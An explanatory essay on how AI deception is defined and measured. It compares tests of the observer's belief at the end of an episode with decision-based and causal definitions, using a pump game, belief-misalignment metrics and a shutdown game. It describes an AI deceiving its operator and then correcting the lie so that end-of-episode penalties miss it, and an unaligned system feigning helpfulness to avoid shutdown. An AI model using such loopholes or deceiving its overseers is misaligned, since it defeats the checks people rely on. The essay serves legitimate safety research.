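# Defining AI deception by what the observer does while misled

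## How an agent can mislead someone and still leave them with true beliefs

AI deception is commonly defined as behaviour by an AI system that gives a person or another system a false belief and serves some end other than the truth. It can be a plain lie, a bluff in a game, a flattering answer or a well-timed silence. Researchers want a definition exact enough to apply to a transcript or build into training, and they often argue about whether a machine must intend to mislead for its behaviour to count as deception. They discuss timing less, even though a belief can be false at noon and true by one o'clock, and someone who checks at one will find nothing wrong.

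### A faulty pump

A plant has a pump that is faulty with probability 0.2. An AI system monitors the pump and knows its condition. A human operator, who cannot see the condition, decides whether to run the pump or stop it. One day the pump is faulty. The AI tells the operator that the pump is safe, and the operator runs it. The AI then reports the fault. Later an auditor asks the operator what they believe about the pump, and the operator correctly answers that it is faulty.

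The AI here is the agent and the operator is the observer. One episode runs from the AI's first message to the auditor's question. The AI followed a mislead-then-correct strategy, in which it gave the operator a false belief, let the operator act on it, and corrected it before the auditor asked.

The payoffs come in a low-stakes and a high-stakes version, which differ only in how much it costs to run a faulty pump.

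| | Operator, low stakes | Operator, high stakes | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a safe pump | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run a faulty pump | −3 | −9 | 1 |
| Stop the pump | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the AI says nothing. At low stakes, running the pump is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 to the operator on average, and stopping is worth 0, so the operator runs it. At high stakes, running it is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the operator stops. The break-even chance of a fault is 25% at low stakes and 10% at high stakes, and the prior of 20% falls between the two.

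At high stakes, the lie changes the operator's decision from "stop" to "run". At low stakes, the operator would have run the pump anyway, and the same lie only withholds the one fact that would have stopped them. An honest AI would be useful in both cases, because an operator who ran the pump only when it was safe would earn 0.8 on average, whatever the stakes.

### The traditional definition has no clock in it

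Philosophers tend to start from the dictionary definition of deceiving, which is causing someone to believe what is false, and then narrow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional version as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Under this definition, an AI with a broken sensor that reports "safe" in good faith has not deceived the operator, even though the operator is just as wrong. Philosophers who insist on intention often use "mislead" for the wider class that includes accidents.

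The philosopher Thomas Carson loosened one condition, requiring only that the deceiver not believe what they convey, rather than that they believe the opposite. In the encyclopedia's example, Michael has no opinion about the state of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, when it is in fact dangerous. On Carson's version, Michael has deceived her. An AI would be in Michael's position if it called the pump safe to get it running without ever looking at the sensor readings. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) applies this version to AI, defining deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not hold.

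Deceiving does not require a false statement either. "It passed its last inspection" could be true and still mislead someone if the fault developed afterwards and the AI knew.

None of these versions specifies when to assess the belief. The encyclopedia does point out that "deceive" is a success verb, so nobody has deceived anyone until a false belief exists, but this leaves open whether the belief must still exist when somebody checks. The natural reading is surely that it need not, so the AI deceived the operator as soon as the operator believed the pump was safe, and the later report did not change that.

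Psychologists also call a study deceptive even if its participants go home knowing the truth. The American Psychological Association's ethical standards, which Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* reproduces, allow experiments that deceive participants under certain conditions. One is that the psychologists explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the participant finishes.

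Definitions written for AI often have the same gap. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) restates a widely used definition from Park and colleagues, which defines AI deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth. Shkolnikov's own definition is stricter about the mechanism, requiring an output that misrepresents what the system knows and an intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective. Neither definition specifies when the belief must be false.

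### At the end, or at the choice

Applying such a definition to a real system requires choosing when to measure the observer's beliefs. An end-of-episode test measures them after the interaction and counts deception only if the observer's belief is then false, or worse than it was at the start. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this type, belief misalignment, and also used it as a training penalty. The approach is attractive because it takes one set of questions at one moment and does not penalise an agent for a conversation in which things became clear only gradually.

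A decision-based definition counts a false belief as deceptive when it shapes the observer's choice. In the pump example, the operator is right about the fault by the end of the episode, so a test applied then finds no false belief about it. A decision-based definition still counts the case as deception, because the operator believed the faulty pump was safe when they chose to run it.

*AI Deception*, a recent survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), gives a decision-based definition of deception. At a single time step, the system sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts. The signal is deceptive if the action brings the system an actual or potential gain, the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, and that belief differs from what the system itself believes. A false belief that lasts for one decision is therefore enough, and the survey uses a separate term,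 "sustained deception", for cases where the receiver's beliefs keep diverging from the truth to the system's benefit. The definition does not require intention. It also compares the receiver's belief with the system's belief rather than with the facts, so a receiver could in principle count as deceived while holding a true belief.

A broader definition could count every false belief an agent induces, however briefly it lasts. Research on deceptive path planning, in which an agent tries to hide where it is heading, does roughly this. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a step along a route as deceptive if an observer who has watched so far does not yet rate the true destination above the alternatives. Every route has a "last deceptive point", after which the observer can identify the destination. *Repeated Deceptive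 Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the observer even more information. The observer guesses the destination from the first part of the route, then receives the whole route and the true destination once the episode ends, and learns from them for next time. The agent still succeeds at deception whenever the guess was wrong. An end-of-episode test would find no deception in any of this research, because the observer always knows the true destination by the time the agent arrives.

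Cao and colleagues give the example of a truck carrying cash through a city. A robber who learns the destination only once the truck has arrived can't use the information, which is why nobody in that field minds that the observer ends up with a true belief. This argument is already about decisions, even though the formal definition concerns only beliefs.

For most purposes, a definition of deception that counts every passing false belief is too broad. If the AI says "safe" but takes it back five seconds later, before the operator has reached the switch, it perhaps deserves some criticism, but the operator still chooses knowing the truth. A decision-based definition excludes this case while still covering the pump case. Its drawback is that someone has to say which choices a belief bears on. The traditional definition doesn't require this, because it counts a false belief about anything.

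The timing of the auditor's check matters more when the test is used in training. Suppose a developer subtracts a penalty *c* from the AI's payoff whenever the auditor finds that the operator has a false belief, and the operator acts on whatever the AI says. When the pump is faulty, an AI that tells the truth at once earns 0, because the pump stops. Lying and staying quiet earns 1 − *c*, while lying and then correcting the lie before the auditor checks earns 1. For any positive penalty, lying and then correcting earns the most, and a larger penalty only gives the AI more reason to make the correction in time.

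A more curious auditor might do better by asking when the AI first knew about the fault. If the AI reports only the fault, the operator may falsely believe that the AI has just discovered it. But the AI can prevent this by also reporting when it learned of the fault, and it loses nothing by doing so because the pump has already run.

### Beliefs, policies and equilibrium

In the formal work, a belief is a probability, or a set of probabilities over the ways the world might be. The operator starts at a 0.2 chance of a fault. When a message arrives, the operator revises that number according to how likely the AI would be to send the message in each case. Abdulhai and colleagues model a trusting listener, who assumes that whatever the speaker states is true with some fixed high probability. If that probability is 95%, the operator assigns a probability of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 to the pump being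 faulty and the AI calling it safe, and 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 to the pump being safe and the AI calling it safe. After hearing "safe", the operator therefore puts the chance of a fault at 0.01 / 0.77, or about 1.3%, and expects running the pump to be worth 0.87 even at high stakes. The operator will run it at high stakes as long as they think the AI is right more than about 69% of the time.

A probability of 1.3% is not simply true or false, so a definition of deception that requires a false belief is hard to apply to it. Formal definitions avoid this problem by using either the distance between the probability and the truth or whether the observer acts as though certain.

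A policy is a rule for what someone does in each situation they can tell apart, possibly with some randomness. In the example, the AI's opening policy is to say "safe" whether or not the pump is safe. The operator's policy is to run the pump on hearing "safe" and stop it otherwise. A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected payoff, given everyone else's policies. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone is playing a best response, so nobody can gain by changing only their own policy.

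At low stakes, it is an equilibrium for the AI to always say "safe" and the operator to always run the pump. The operator knows that the message carries no information, keeps their belief at 0.2, and runs the pump because the average payoff from doing so is still 0.2. The AI gets a payoff of 1 every time and cannot do better.

At high stakes there is no equilibrium in which the pump runs. If some message made the operator more likely to run it, the AI would send that message whatever the pump's condition. An operator who understood this would learn nothing from the message, stay at 0.2, and stop the pump. So the high-stakes lie works only on an operator who trusts the AI more than its policy warrants. This is plausible, since the AI may have been honest for a year, but a definition that applied only at equilibrium would miss it.

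### The pump as a causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends such graphs to situations with several decision-makers, using circles for matters of chance, squares for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. The graph for the pump example has a circle for the pump's condition, a square for the AI's message, a square for the operator's choice, and a diamond for each party's payoff. An arrow runs from the condition to the message, because the AI sees the condition, and another runs from the message to the choice. The operator's payoff depends on both the condition and the choice, while the AI's depends only on the choice.

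No arrow runs from the pump's condition to the operator's choice because the operator doesn't observe that condition, which gives the AI a chance to mislead them. Similarly, in an example from Hammond and colleagues, an automated hiring system observes whether an applicant went to university but not whether the applicant is hard-working. Ward and colleagues draw a dotted arrow for what a decision-maker observes and a solid one for every other dependence, which makes such gaps easier to spot.

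The arrows in the causal graph never form a loop, so a later event cannot affect an earlier one. The AI sends its correction in a second message, after the operator has made the choice. The correction can therefore affect what the operator tells the auditor, but not the choice itself. A test at the end of the episode misses the damage because it measures only what is true after the correction.

Because the arrows stand for causes, we can also change the graph and work out what would have happened. The fullest version is a structural causal game, in which each chance outcome is a fixed function of its causes and a random term. This lets us take a particular day, keep its random terms the same, change one thing and recompute the rest. If we keep the pump faulty and add the missing arrow from its condition to the operator's choice, the operator sees the fault and stops the pump whether the stakes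 are low or high.

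## Measurements that score the observer's final belief

Belief misalignment, which Abdulhai and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best example of how an end-of-episode test behaves because it comes with a formula, a comparison against human ratings and a training experiment. The formula has the same loophole as the audit in the pump example, and checking the observer's beliefs more often does not close it.

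### How belief misalignment works

Abdulhai and colleagues had pairs of language models talk to each other. One model, the agent, had private information and the goal of getting something from the other, the observer, which was not told to be suspicious. In the four tasks, a seller tries to get a buyer to visit a house, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy, a charity worker asks a donor for part of a $2 bonus, and two players divide up books, hats and balls without knowing what each item is worth to the other player. The first three tasks each involve five yes-or-no facts, such as whether the house has a garage. On each of up to ten turns, the agent can tell the truth about each fact, lie about it or leave it out, which makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations per turn.

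Another language model reads the conversation and estimates what the observer believes about each fact. Let D be the distance between those beliefs and the truth. For yes-or-no beliefs, this is the number of facts the observer has wrong. The score (Equation 5 in the paper) is then

belief misalignment = (Dₙ − D₀) / n

where D₀ is the distance before the agent's first message, Dₙ is the distance after the last one, and n is the number of messages. A positive score means that the observer ended up further from the truth. Subtracting D₀ ensures that the agent does not answer for mistakes the observer already had.

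The approach is attractive because it catches an agent that misleads without lying. In one of the paper's examples, a support agent is selling a laptop that has no touchscreen. When the customer asks about the touchscreen, the agent talks about a "responsive panel" and a fluid workflow. A judge that looks for deceptive statements scores the conversation zero, but the customer ends up wrong about three of the laptop's five features.

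### What the experiments found

Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations, 15 from each task, for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Abdulhai and colleagues then compared five automatic measures with those ratings.

| Measure | What it averages over the agent's messages | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Net change in distance from the truth | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | Total change in beliefs, in any direction | 0.738 |
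| Deception count | Whether a judge model calls the message deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Whether a judge model calls the message false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | A judge model's rating from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

Belief misalignment had the highest correlation, 0.788, but only by a small margin. With 60 conversations, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.67 to 0.87.

The comparison probably did not test the loophole. The seller could have lied and later corrected the lie, because it chose between truth and lies on every turn. But none of the five conversations the paper prints in full contains a false statement that the agent later corrects, and the paper does not print the 60 conversations that people rated. The tasks also leave little room for the strategy. The observer decides at the end of the conversation, when the donor names a sum or the buyer says whether they will come,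 so the final belief is roughly the belief behind the decision. An end-of-episode test is therefore a reasonable substitute for a decision-based one in these tasks. The two tests can give different results when the agent can keep talking after the observer has acted.

Belief misalignment averaged 0.41 on a normalised scale of 0 to 1 across eight older models that were not instructed to deceive. The study's headline figure, that models deceive in about 26% of turns by default, seems to come from a different measure, since it matches the average deception count across the four tasks, 0.263.

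Abdulhai and colleagues tested the measure as a training penalty by training Llama 3.1 8B on the house task with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns more reward. They computed the reward once, after the conversation had ended. The trained model scored 0.11 on the measure, against 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, which is the 77.6% reduction they report. Its reward on the task fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, though they describe this as no significant sacrifice.

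A percentage reduction also depends on where the scale's zero is. Scores on the house task generally ran from −1 to 0.5 before normalisation. If the normalisation was linear, a conversation that left the buyer as accurate as before would score about 0.67, and the untrained model's 0.49 would mean that buyers typically ended up better informed than they started.

The fall in task reward is some evidence that the trained model did not learn to lie first and correct the lie later, since an agent using that strategy would probably keep its sales. But because buyers decided at the end, the model had hardly any opportunity to try it.

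### A single reading at the end

All of these scores rest on a language model's guess about what another language model believes, and the guesses can be strange. In the charity example, the donor starts out wrongly believing that the charity has a team of full-time staff and that it has already helped 100 children. After seven readings, the donor is wrong about the same two facts, so the score would be 0. The eighth and last reading adds two more errors, which raises the score to (4 − 2) / 8 = 0.25.

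Both of the new errors make the charity look worse, although Abdulhai and colleagues present this as a donor misled into optimism. The donor now supposedly believes that the charity has high administrative costs and is not about to open a community kitchen in Kenya, even though the charity worker had talked about the kitchen in nearly every message and the donor had just pledged $1.50. The last estimate was most likely wrong, and a test that relies only on that estimate can't reduce the error by averaging it with others.

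Some of the averages are also odd. On the house task, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 0.68 with no special instruction, 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the model may overcorrect when told to be truthful, for example by adding too many caveats. Noisy belief estimates could also produce these scores.

Observers simulated by language models may also be unrealistic. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared real people with language models simulating people being persuaded. A judge model scored real participants 80.0 out of 100 for human-likeness and ordinary simulated participants 64.7.

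Their data on people also show that a final reading can understate how far beliefs moved during a conversation. GPT-5 argued against each participant's initial view, and the participants reported their belief after every message. Of 84 people, 44 barely moved, while the other 40 shifted substantially early on and then partly drifted back without being corrected. If they had made a choice before drifting back, they would have based it on a belief that the final reading missed. The topics were mostly matters of opinion, such as whether social media makes people stupid, so this is not a study of deception.

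### Why a correction cancels a lie

A small addition to one of Abdulhai and colleagues' examples shows the loophole. Two countries are negotiating over a shared river. Country A cares most about irrigation but claims that hydropower is now its priority, and Country B lets it keep its full irrigation volumes. The conversation gets a high belief misalignment score, 0.72. If Country A revealed its real priorities once the deal was done, Country B's final beliefs would become accurate and the score would fall to zero or below, even though the deal would be the same.

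It might seem that the solution is to score every message as it arrives. Suppose a buyer correctly believes that a house has no garage. The seller says it has one, the buyer pays a deposit, and the seller then admits the truth. The lie moves the buyer one fact further from the truth, for a score of +1, and the admission moves them back, for a score of −1. The total is 0, exactly what the end-of-episode test gives. The same thing happens in every conversation, because each intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

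(D₁ − D₀) + (D₂ − D₁) + … + (Dₙ − Dₙ₋₁) = Dₙ − D₀

Abdulhai and colleagues note this identity in an appendix as a way to save computation. It also means that penalizing the change at every turn is the same as applying a single penalty at the end. The agent is penalized when it lies and gets an equal reward when it corrects the lie.

Discounting changes this only slightly. Reinforcement learning often gives later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a factor g, a little below 1, for each step of delay. The refund then comes later than the charge and is worth a little less. The discounted total is

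gⁿ⁻¹Dₙ − D₀ + (1 − g)(D₁ + gD₂ + … + gⁿ⁻²Dₙ₋₁)

so the intermediate distances do count, but only at a weight of 1 − g, with further discounting for later turns. If g is 0.99, the garage lie costs 1 if the seller never corrects it, and 0.01 if the seller corrects it on the next turn. Waiting ten turns costs about 0.10. This leftover charge depends on how long the false belief lasts, whereas the harm depends on whether the buyer paid the deposit in the meantime. Even the leftover disappears if the designer discounts the new distance before subtracting the old one, scoring each turn as gDₜ − Dₜ₋₁. The total is then gⁿDₙ − D₀, with no intermediate terms.

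To penalize the lie, a designer has to treat the two directions differently, for example by penalizing each move of the buyer's belief away from the truth and giving no credit for a move towards it. The seller then gets a penalty of 1 for the garage lie, whatever happens afterwards. But the seller also gets the same penalty for a lie they take back before the buyer acts, and for an honest remark that the buyer briefly misunderstands.

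### Counting every change of belief

Deceptive regret came second in the comparison with human ratings. Abdulhai and colleagues named it after a 2024 definition that also involves the observer's payoff, but their version (Equation 4) involves only beliefs. It adds up how much the observer's beliefs change after each message, in whatever direction, and divides by the number of messages, so a later change back doesn't cancel an earlier one. "Total belief movement" would be a plainer name.

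The garage lie and its correction each change one belief, so they score 2 / 2 = 1 and the measure detects the strategy. But a seller who truthfully corrects two of the buyer's mistakes in two messages gets the same score. The paper gives a fuller example, in which an honest seller describes a house to a buyer who starts with two wrong beliefs.

| Reading | Facts the buyer has wrong | Change in distance | Beliefs that changed |
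|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | | |
| First | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Third | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | | −0.67 | 2 |

Belief misalignment correctly gives this seller a very low score. Total belief movement gives the seller a 2, on a task where scores generally run from 0 to 2.5. Penalizing total belief movement would reward an agent for telling the observer nothing new.

The table also contains two temporary errors. At the first reading, the buyer supposedly stops believing that there is a backyard, which the seller has not yet mentioned, and at the second, that the neighbourhood is quiet, which the seller has already told them. Both errors are gone by the end. The seller did not cause them by lying, but belief misalignment would not have counted them even if lies had caused them.

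A measure with this flaw still had a correlation of 0.738 with human ratings, which is a little surprising. Corrected lies and honest explanations both change the observer's beliefs a lot without leaving the observer further from the truth, so the two belief measures score them differently. Both measures tracked the ratings fairly well, which hints that the 60 conversations contained few corrected lies or honest explanations.

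### Judging the messages instead

Other measurements label what the agent says instead of scoring beliefs. In *WOLF* (2025), a study of language models playing the social deduction game Werewolf, the speaker rates its own honesty after each statement, and the other players record how honest they think it was. *LH-Deception* (2025) uses an auditor that reads a long interaction after it ends and flags deception step by step. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a set of auditing tools from Microsoft, marks a conversation as failed if a prohibited behaviour such as inventing evidence appears in it.

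Any of these methods could catch the garage lie, but they would give the same label to a lie that cost the buyer a deposit and to one that the seller immediately withdrew. Their results also depend heavily on the judge. When Fogliato and colleagues audited GPT-5.5 for deception, 80% of 120 conversations passed with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, and 95% of the same conversations passed with Grok 4.3. When GPT-5.5 judged its own conversations, 82% passed, close to Opus's figure. But of the 36 conversations that Opus or GPT-5.5 failed, both failed only 10.

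### Deceptive path planning

In deceptive path planning, the agent's arrival reveals its destination, so researchers needed a measure that looked at the journey instead.

*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) defines deception one step at a time. The observer knows the map and the possible destinations, and assumes that the agent is taking an efficient route. For each destination, the observer takes the lowest path cost from the agent's current position and subtracts the lowest path cost from the start. The lower the result, the more probable the observer considers that destination. A step is truthful only if the observer considers the real destination more probable than every other, so a tie counts as deception.

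The agent does better the later it reaches its last deceptive point, after which every step is truthful. Masters and Sardina measure lateness by how much of the necessary journey is complete at that point, which is the lowest path cost from the start to the destination minus the lowest path cost from that point on. Counting steps would be a poor measure, because the agent could add steps by driving in circles.

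They also worked out how long the deception can last. Suppose the real destination and a decoy are each 10 km from the start and 6 km from each other. On the road from the decoy to the real destination, the observer begins to favour the real one when the agent is (6 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 3 km from it. Any closer, and the observer favours the real destination whatever route the agent took, so the agent can complete at most 7 of the 10 km while hiding where it is going.

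In tests on 50 problems using video-game maps, their best method kept every route deceptive up to this limit, with routes about 15% longer than the shortest. Heading for a decoy first also worked, but those routes were 74% longer. Even the shortest routes, which the planner chose without considering the observer, were deceptive 78% of the time when the agent was a tenth of the way to the limit, so the definition also covers a lot of ambiguity that isn't meant to mislead.

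The rule that arrival reveals the destination has an exception. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) models an observer who uses each belief as the starting point for the next. In the paper's example, this observer still rates the wrong destination as more probable after the agent has reached its real one. An end-of-episode test would find deception there, but only because the observer is slow to change their mind.

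Price, Pereira and colleagues later extended the idea from routes to plans in general in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*. In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026) let an agent plan a few steps at a time and adjust the weight it gives to deception as it goes, so it can choose when to stop misleading the observer.

The last deceptive point marks when the observer stops being misled, but not when the observer acts. In Masters and Sardina's example, a convoy is taking a VIP to one of five places, and an observer plans to send an assassin once they know which. If the assassin needs an hour to get into position, the observer's belief an hour before the convoy arrives is the one that matters. A route can have a very late last deceptive point and still give away the destination an hour before arrival, because the definition allows truthful steps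 before the last deceptive point.

Cao and colleagues report the number of steps after the last deceptive point, but they also tested the consequences of the observer's belief. Simulated pirates chased the agent by heading for whichever destination the observer currently thought most likely, and the researchers counted how often the pirates caught it. The pirates caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience over 400 episodes. They had the least success against an agent trained to anticipate how the observer would learn.

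## Causal theory: would the observer have chosen differently on seeing the truth?

A lie about the pump matters because the operator would have stopped the pump if they had seen the fault. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) bases its definition of deception on a comparison between the choice the observer makes and the choice they would make if they could see the fact in question. This avoids having to estimate the observer's beliefs or decide when to measure them.

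The approach draws partly on *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), which defined deception in words, by its effects. Under that definition, an agent deceives an observer if the observer responds in a way that benefits the agent and would make sense if some false claim were true. Withholding a signal can count, and the agent need not intend to mislead. Ward and colleagues put this kind of definition into mathematical form, which made it considerably broader.

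### The model and the added arrow

A multi-agent influence model is a graph like the one for the pump, with numbers attached. Each chance event has a probability given its causes, and each payoff is a fixed function of its causes. The players set the probabilities of their decisions by choosing policies, so the model doesn't specify them. Once every player has a policy, the model gives the probability of every possible outcome.

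To find out what the observer would do if they saw a fact V, we add the missing arrow from V to the observer's decision, as in the pump example, and let the observer choose a best response. Nothing else needs rewriting, because the decision had no formula. The only restriction is that V can't be a consequence of the decision, because the arrow would then create a loop.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) also adds an arrow from a fact to a decision, but to study a single decision-maker. It says a fact has "value of information" if adding the arrow raises the best payoff the decision-maker can achieve. Ward and colleagues add the arrow to somebody else's decision and check whether the choice changes.

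### Influence, signalling and deception

The definition has three stages, all of which assume the players are at a Nash equilibrium. Let O be one of the observer's decisions.

The agent has an *influence incentive* over O if it has some policy that is not a best response and that would change O, whichever best responses the other players make to it. In other words, the observer would have chosen differently if the agent had played some policy that serves the agent less well.

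An agent has an influence incentive over the observer's choice if some worse policy would have changed that choice. Despite what the name suggests, the agent need not gain anything from the choice. If every policy earns the agent the same, every policy is a best response, so the agent has no influence incentive over anything.

The agent has a *signalling incentive* about V if there exists a decision O of the observer's such that

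1. the agent has an influence incentive over O, and
2. once the arrow from V to O is in place, the agent has no influence incentive over O at any equilibrium.

If the agent's influence disappears when the observer can see V, that influence must have worked through what the observer thought about V. The signal may carry no information, because an agent that gains by keeping the observer ignorant of V also has a signalling incentive about V.

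The agent has a *deception incentive* about V if there exists a decision O of the observer's such that

1. the agent has an incentive to signal V to the observer at O, and
2. with everyone else's policy held fixed, O differs from what the observer would choose under every best response available to someone who sees V.

The second condition separates deception from honest signalling. An agent that communicates the truth also influences the observer, but the observer then does what they would have done if they had seen V themselves.

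The last two definitions require only that "there exists" a decision meeting their conditions, so one choice is enough. An observer might make ten choices and know the truth for nine of them, and the agent could still have a deception incentive because of the tenth. The arrow goes to that one decision, and neither condition depends on what the observer knows afterwards. The auditor should know that an end-of-episode test in effect checks only the observer's last decision.

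### The shutdown game

In the paper's main example, a human must decide whether to shut down an AI system. The system is either aligned, meaning it shares the human's preferences, or unaligned, and only the system knows which it is. The system first chooses whether to help people, and then the human makes the shutdown decision.

Let V be 1 if the system is aligned and −1 if it isn't. Let A be 1 if it helps and −1 if it doesn't, and let O be 1 if the human leaves it on and −1 if the human shuts it down. The system's payoff is V × A + 10 × O, and the human's is V × O. So an aligned system prefers to help and a misaligned one prefers not to, but both care far more about staying on. In the table, the system's payoff comes first.

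| | Human leaves it on | Human shuts it down |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned, helps | 11, 1 | −9, −1 |
| Aligned, doesn't help | 9, 1 | −11, −1 |
| Unaligned, helps | 9, −1 | −11, 1 |
| Unaligned, doesn't help | 11, −1 | −9, 1 |

In one equilibrium, the system always helps, and the human would shut it down only if it didn't. An unaligned system would rather not help, but it does because helping earns it 9 and revealing that it is unaligned earns it −9.

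Ward and colleagues give the two types equal probability. Since both types help, the human learns nothing about the system's type from its help, and leaving it on and shutting it down are both worth 0 on average. Leaving it on is therefore a best response, but so is shutting it down. Always helping would still be the system's best policy even if the human shut down helpful systems as often as nine times in ten.

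The example is cleaner if 60% of systems are aligned. Leaving the system on is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the human and shutting it down is worth −0.2, so the human has a reason to leave it on. The three tests apply as follows.

For influence, the comparison is with a system that helps only if it is aligned. Against the human's equilibrium policy, this system would earn 0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × 9 = 3 on average, compared with 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 9 = 10.2 for always helping, so helping only if aligned is not a best response. The human's best response to such a system is to shut it down whenever it doesn't help. The human would then shut it down 40% of the time instead of never, so the system has an influence incentive.

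To check for signalling, we add the arrow from V to the human's decision. The human can then see the system's type, and shuts down unaligned systems and leaves aligned ones on, whatever the system does. (The paper's text swaps the two types at this step, but its payoffs require the order given here.) Because the system's behavior no longer influences the human's decision, the system has a signalling incentive.

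The test for deception compares the human's choices with and without seeing the system's type. At equilibrium, the human never shuts the system down. If they saw its type, they would shut it down 40% of the time. The system therefore has an incentive to deceive the human about its type, and the human earns 0.2 on average instead of the 1 they could have earned.

This verdict applies to the system's whole policy, including the 60% of cases in which the system is aligned and the human is right to leave it on. It is also specific to one equilibrium, and games of this kind often have several. This game has a second equilibrium, in which neither type helps and the human would shut down any system that helped. The system has a deception incentive there too, but in other games the verdict could depend on the equilibrium. Ward and colleagues planned to narrow the choice by admitting only the more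 rational equilibria.

### What follows from the definition

Ward and colleagues prove that nobody has an incentive to signal V to an observer who already sees V at every decision, and so nobody has an incentive to deceive them about it. Adding arrows from V to the observer's decisions changes nothing if they are already there, so an agent with an incentive to signal V would both have and lack an influence incentive in the same game.

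The condition must hold for *every* decision the observer makes. An operator is safe from deception about the fault if they see it before starting the pump, but not if they see it only afterwards. The observer must also see the fact itself, since hearing about it from the agent is a different arrow in the causal diagram.

The other two results concern truthful policies. An agent's policy is truthful about V if, however the other players best respond to it, the observer acts as they could have acted on seeing V. This standard is demanding, and it does not depend on whether the agent's statements are literally true. For example, a system that never speaks can have a truthful policy if its behaviour reveals its type.

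At an equilibrium, an agent with a truthful policy never has a deception incentive. If there are also only two players and a signalling incentive, the agent has a deception incentive exactly when its policy is not truthful.

Either all of the observer's best responses to the agent would remain best responses if the observer saw V, or none would. Suppose the observer's policy at equilibrium would remain one. It then earns as much as any policy that can use V. Every other best response to the agent earns the same, and an observer who saw V could still follow it by ignoring V. It would therefore also remain a best response.

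The argument fails when there is a third player, because that player's behaviour may decide whether the truth reaches the observer. The agent's policy might then convey the truth at the actual equilibrium but not under some other combination of best responses. Such a policy is not truthful, even though the agent has no deception incentive.

The last theorem is that a truthful agent is best for the observer. It assumes that there are two players and that the agent affects the observer's payoff only through the observer's decision. The shutdown game meets the second condition because the human's payoff depends on the system's type and on whether the human leaves the system on, and help is worth nothing in itself.

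Suppose instead that the human gains 3 whenever the system helps. With 60% of systems aligned, the human earns 0.2 + 3 = 3.2 when every system helps in order to stay on. If the unaligned systems showed that they were unaligned, the human would earn 1 from making the right choice every time and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from the help, for a total of 2.8. The human is better off when unaligned systems pretend to be aligned, because they then help too.

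The theorem also needs V to be the only thing the agent could usefully reveal, a condition the paper doesn't state. For example, a pump might fail at the seal or at the motor. If an AI reports truthfully on the seal and reveals nothing about the motor, the operator would still do better with an AI that reported truthfully on both. All three games in the paper meet this condition, so the gap affects how far the theorem extends but not the examples.

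### Deception without a motive or a secret

In SmartVault, which Ward and colleagues adapted from an example by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, an AI knows whether a diamond is still in a vault. There is a 50% chance that it is. The AI can say plainly whether the diamond is there, or give an extremely precise prediction in coordinates that the human can't interpret. It gets a payoff of 1 for the precise prediction and 0 for the plain answer. The human then guesses whether the diamond is there and gets a payoff of 1 for being right.

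In every equilibrium, the AI gives the coordinates, and the human guesses and is wrong half the time. A policy of answering plainly and truthfully would have been worse for the AI and would have changed the human's guess, so the AI has an influence incentive. A human who could see into the vault would always be right, whatever the AI did, so the AI also has a signalling incentive. The human's guess differs from the one they would make if they saw into the vault, so the AI has a deception incentive.

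We have to compare the choices run by run. A human who tosses a coin and a human who can see into the vault both say "diamond" half the time, and their answers differ only in particular runs. The structural causal games of Hammond and colleagues allow this comparison.

It is odd to call this deception. The AI gains nothing from a wrong guess, and the human has a justified 50% estimate rather than a false belief. By the same test, a surveyor who earns more for a technical report than for a readable one would have an incentive to deceive the client.

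In the third game, the agent doesn't know the fact. An AI in a nuclear command system can pass a secret intelligence report to a human commander or block it, but can't read it. The report indicates whether an attack is coming. The commander wants to launch only if an attack is coming, and earns 1 for the right decision and −1 for the wrong one. The AI earns 1 if the commander doesn't launch and −1 if they do.

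The AI's best policy depends on how probable an attack is. If the probability is 70%, a commander without the report would always launch, which gives the AI −1. A commander with the report would launch 70% of the time, which gives the AI −0.4 on average. The AI therefore passes the report on. It has a signalling incentive but no deception incentive, because the commander does what the report warrants.

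If the probability is 30%, a commander without the report never launches, and the AI gets 1. With the report, they would launch 30% of the time, and the AI would get 0.4 on average. So the AI blocks the report and has a deception incentive. The commander gets 0.4 on average instead of 1, although they know they haven't seen the report and the AI knows no more than they do.

### For and against a broad definition

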